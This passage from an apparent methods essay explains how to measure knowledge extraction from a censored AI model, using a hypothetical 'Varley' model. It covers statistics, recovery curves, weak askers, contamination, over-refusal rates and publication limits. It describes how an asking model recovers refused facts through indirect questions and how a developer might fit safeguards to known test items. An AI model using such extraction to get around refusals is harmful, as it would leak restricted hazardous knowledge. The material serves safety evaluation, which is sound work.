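Guessing reduces the measured gain but not the share recovered. If the asking model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, it knew 8% of the answers with web search, 44% with the censored model and about 73% with the helpful-only model. The censored model therefore raised knowledge by 36 points and accuracy by 27. The share recovered is still 55%, because correcting for guessing multiplies both models' gains over web search by 4/3.

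### What a refusal benchmark would report

The Varley model refuses 190 of the 200 questions when the tester asks them directly. A benchmark that counted refusals would give it a refusal rate of 95%, or an attack success rate of at most 5%. In the original runs of Marshall and colleagues' test, only two of the 52 models refused more than 95% of the dangerous questions. By that standard, the Varley model would be among the safest available, even though the asker recovered more than half of what it withheld.

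Marshall and colleagues note that their measure describes a model's refusal policy and cannot show how useful an answer would be to an attacker. They also call it an upper bound on the information a user can get. That is true if the user asks only the forbidden questions, but a user who asks other questions can get more. The Varley model answered only ten forbidden questions, yet it helped the asking model answer 54 more questions correctly than web search did. Their test didn't cover jailbreaks or conversations with several messages.

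A model that refused everything would have an uplift of zero without being good, so the tester also has to count how often a model refuses ordinary users. Marshall and colleagues included 144 harmless questions, many on subjects close to the dangerous ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of dangerous questions (96.4%), answered only 76.3%.

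For the Varley model, the harmless set should include questions about descaling kettles and about the region's railways and canals. Refusals of the railway questions would show how much harmless information users lose when the developer tries to prevent the inferences. That loss may be small, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on harmless questions hardly changed when its rate on dangerous ones rose by 28 points.

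### How precise is the result?

Before running the test, the tester should write down the main comparison, the rule for excluding questions and the results that would support each conclusion. Otherwise, the tester could run five arms and several askers and then report whichever difference looks most interesting. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability, while a higher score would only mean that more tests are needed.

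Because every arm uses the same questions, the tester can compare the answers question by question. In the Varley test, the asking model was right on 50 questions both with web search alone and with the Varley model's help, and wrong on 72 both times. It gained 66 correct answers with the Varley model and lost 12. With g answers gained, l lost and n questions in total, the standard error of the uplift is

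SE = √{[(g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²] / n}.

This gives a standard error of √[(0.39 − 0.0729)/200], or about 4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 19 to 35 points. Without pairing, it would run from 18 to 36. Pairing narrows the interval because some questions are easy or hard in both arms, and Miller recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions.

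*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a false-positive rate of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. At that rate, the interval for the Varley test is 16 to 38 points, which still excludes zero. The share recovered needs its own interval, because the 49 points in its denominator are also an estimate. The tester can calculate one by repeatedly drawing 200 questions from the test at random, with replacement, and working out the share each time.

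### Questions that depend on each other

These intervals assume that the 200 questions are independent. If they come from 40 documents with five questions each, one leaked clue about a document may give away several answers at once. The standard error then grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between the gains on questions from the same document. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is about 1.7, and the interval widens to between 13 and 41 points. If the gains within each document were perfectly correlated, the test would effectively have 40 questions instead of 200.

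On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller reports that the standard error tripled once he allowed for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the correct intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals that allow for both pairing and related answers, so testers don't have to write the formulas themselves.

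The asking model should also start each question with no memory of the others. If it retains the fact that the second factory was in Ostby, it can use that fact on later questions, and the score will depend on the order of the questions. A real asker would remember earlier answers, so the tester could add a separate run in which the asking model keeps its notes. Each such run is a single investigation of the whole archive, so the tester would need several to see how much the result varies.

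### Random variation and the number of questions

The asking model may also answer the same question differently on another day. The tester can measure this by running the web-search arm twice and comparing the results, which should differ only by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test on two samples from the same model. If the two runs differ by ten points, the tester should distrust a ten-point uplift.

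Repeating every question and averaging the results reduces this variation. In a 198-question example by Miller, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect fell from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answered every question ten times instead of once. Further repetition would help less and less, because it can't reduce the variation that comes from having only 198 questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. A lower temperature changes how the model behaves and can make the differences between questions larger. Reading the probabilities of the four answer letters, as Glukhov and colleagues did to calculate IIL, removes the random choice of the final answer. The asking model's questions and the censored model's replies still vary, so the tester needs to repeat the conversations.

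The tester can also work out beforehand how many questions the test needs. Miller's formula gives the number required for a test to detect a real difference δ with 80% probability, at a false-positive rate of 5%. For one answer per question in each arm, it is approximately

n = 7.85 × v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the difference between the two arms on a single question. In the Varley test, 78 of 200 answers changed, so v is at most 0.39. With 200 questions, the tester could reliably detect an uplift of about 12 points. Detecting an uplift of 5 points would take about 1,200 questions if answers changed equally often.

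### Recovery and the number of questions asked

A single score doesn't show how quickly the asking model recovered the answers, so the tester can plot a recovery curve, which gives the asking model's accuracy after different numbers of questions to the censored model. The table compares the Varley model with a hypothetical rival that reaches the same accuracy after 20 questions.

| Questions allowed per fact | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
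|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varley model | 31% | 37% | 46% | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| Rival model | 31% | 33% | 37% | 46% | 58% | 72% |

A test with a limit of 20 questions would rate the two models equally. But within ten questions the Varley model reveals most of what this asker can get from it, while the rival leaks slowly and has not stopped when the test ends. Limiting the number of questions per account would therefore protect the rival much better than the Varley model. It would also be wrong to report the rival's 58% as the most a patient asker could recover.

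The asking model must commit to one final answer at each limit. If the tester counted a question as recovered once the right answer had appeared, the curve would rise even if the asking model were guessing.

Pausing one long conversation at each question limit takes less work than running a new experiment for each, but the results may differ. An asking model told it has 40 questions may use the first five for background, while one told it has only five will ask for the restricted knowledge immediately. The tester should therefore run at least the smallest and largest limits separately. A chart of how often the provider's monitoring flags the account at each limit would show whether a real asker could ask that many questions.

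### Askers that are too weak

A low uplift may only mean that the asking model's questions were poor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as a general problem. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a harmful ability and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

The tester should therefore use several asking models of different strength, and fine-tune at least one of them for the task. Suppose a larger asking model scores 38% with web search and 71% with the Varley model's help. Its uplift is 33 points, compared with 27 for the small one, so the small one had failed to extract some of the Varley model's knowledge. Each asking model also needs its own baseline, because a stronger model may have more knowledge to begin with, as Qwen3-235B did in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

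People may ask better or worse questions than any of these models, so a small trial with people is a useful check on whether the asking models are a reasonable substitute. However, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most studies of this kind to recruit college students, who are likely to be motivated and familiar with AI. It also estimates that approval, experiments and analysis could take weeks to months, by which time the developer may have changed the model.

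Suppose a later version of the Varley model does much better, and with its help the small asking model gains eight correct answers and loses six. The uplift is 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 5. This means that this asker, with 20 questions per fact, probably gained less than about 5 points, but it doesn't show that the new version leaks nothing. Whether 5 points is small enough to ignore depends on which facts are restricted, so the developer should set that limit before seeing the result.

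The interval reflects the choice of questions, so it also doesn't account for askers that the tester didn't try. A larger sample of questions would narrow it without making the asking model more skilful. A tester who wants to report a low result should at least show that the same asker can extract knowledge from a model that is known to leak. The helpful-only arm of the Varley test provides this check. If the asking model had scored only 33% with the helpful-only version, the problem would have been the asker or the questions, and a low score with the censored model would have been uninformative.

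### Questions the models have seen before

If the asking model was trained on the test questions and answers, its accuracy will be high even when it works alone. This leaves less room for improvement, so the measured uplift will be too small. Accuracy in the web-search arm will also be inflated if the answer key is online, so the tester has to block any page that contains the test.

A developer may also have trained the censored model on the questions, deliberately or not. The model might then have learned to withhold clues to those 200 facts while still giving away clues to other facts. Marshall and colleagues hold back some of their questions to detect such training in future.

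The Varley tester could write 250 questions and keep 50 of them secret until the developer has finished changing the model. A much higher uplift on the secret questions would suggest that the developer had fitted the safeguard to the known ones. With 50 questions, the 95% interval extends about 16 points in each direction, so the comparison would reveal only a large difference. The secret questions stop being secret once the tester sends them to a commercial model, unless the provider agrees not to keep or train on them.

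### Harmless subjects and hazardous ones

If a test uses an invented archive instead of information about a real hazard, the tester knows every answer, can publish the results in full, and can train one version of the model with the archive and another without it. Testers can also ask many more questions, because they don't need weapons experts to write and mark them.

But a safeguard may treat the Varley archive differently from real weapons knowledge. Filters trained on examples of dangerous biology won't react to questions about kettles. A model may also store facts from a short extra round of training differently from facts that appeared in thousands of training documents. Deeb and Roger found that invented birthdays were easier to delete than real dates. Nikolić and colleagues distinguish between recovering a model's abilities and recovering something useful for harm, and harmless questions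 can measure only the first.

A developer can use both kinds of question. The harmless set can be large enough to compare askers, plot recovery curves and find mistakes in the procedure. A much smaller hazardous set, restricted to approved people, shows whether the real safeguards give similar results. Suppose the uplift is 27 points on the harmless set and 5 points on 60 hazardous questions. The difference could come from better filters or from facts that are harder to infer, and the developer would need to rerun the hazardous test without the filters to find out which.

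Proxy questions like those in WMDP fall between the two, but the tester first has to check that the censored model refuses them.

### What to publish

*Hashmarks* (2023) points out that a test on bioterrorism, published with its answers, would amount to a public "FAQ" on the subject. The records of an extraction test may be even more dangerous than its questions, because each successful conversation shows how to get a restricted fact from a model in public use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

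Testers can still publish a good deal. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of what models disclose about dangerous biomedical subjects, divides its materials into public and restricted ones. The public part includes the marking scheme, the computer code, the overall results, and versions of the scenarios and request templates with the dangerous details replaced by placeholders. An extraction test could follow the same division:

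- **Public:** the type of knowledge tested, the number and format of the questions, a description of each asker and arm, the exact model versions, the planned analysis, the recovery curves, and the uplift with its interval.
- **Restricted:** the hazardous questions and answers, the full conversations, the sequences of questions that worked, and any asking model that the tester has trained for the task.

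Even harmless questions may need some protection, because developers can train their models to pass a test they have seen. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) released all its prompts but not the models' replies, some of which could have enabled harm. For later versions, the benchmark's developers considered withholding a random part of the questions, delaying publication by about six months, or retiring the question set if they no longer trusted it.

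Keeping the answer key secret also prevents anyone outside the company from finding errors in it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print its statement in the public report. For an extraction test, that body should check the answer key, read a sample of the conversations, and confirm that the developer reported every asker it tried. If a developer tested six askers and published only the three that learned least, the report could be accurate and still badly understate what the model reveals.
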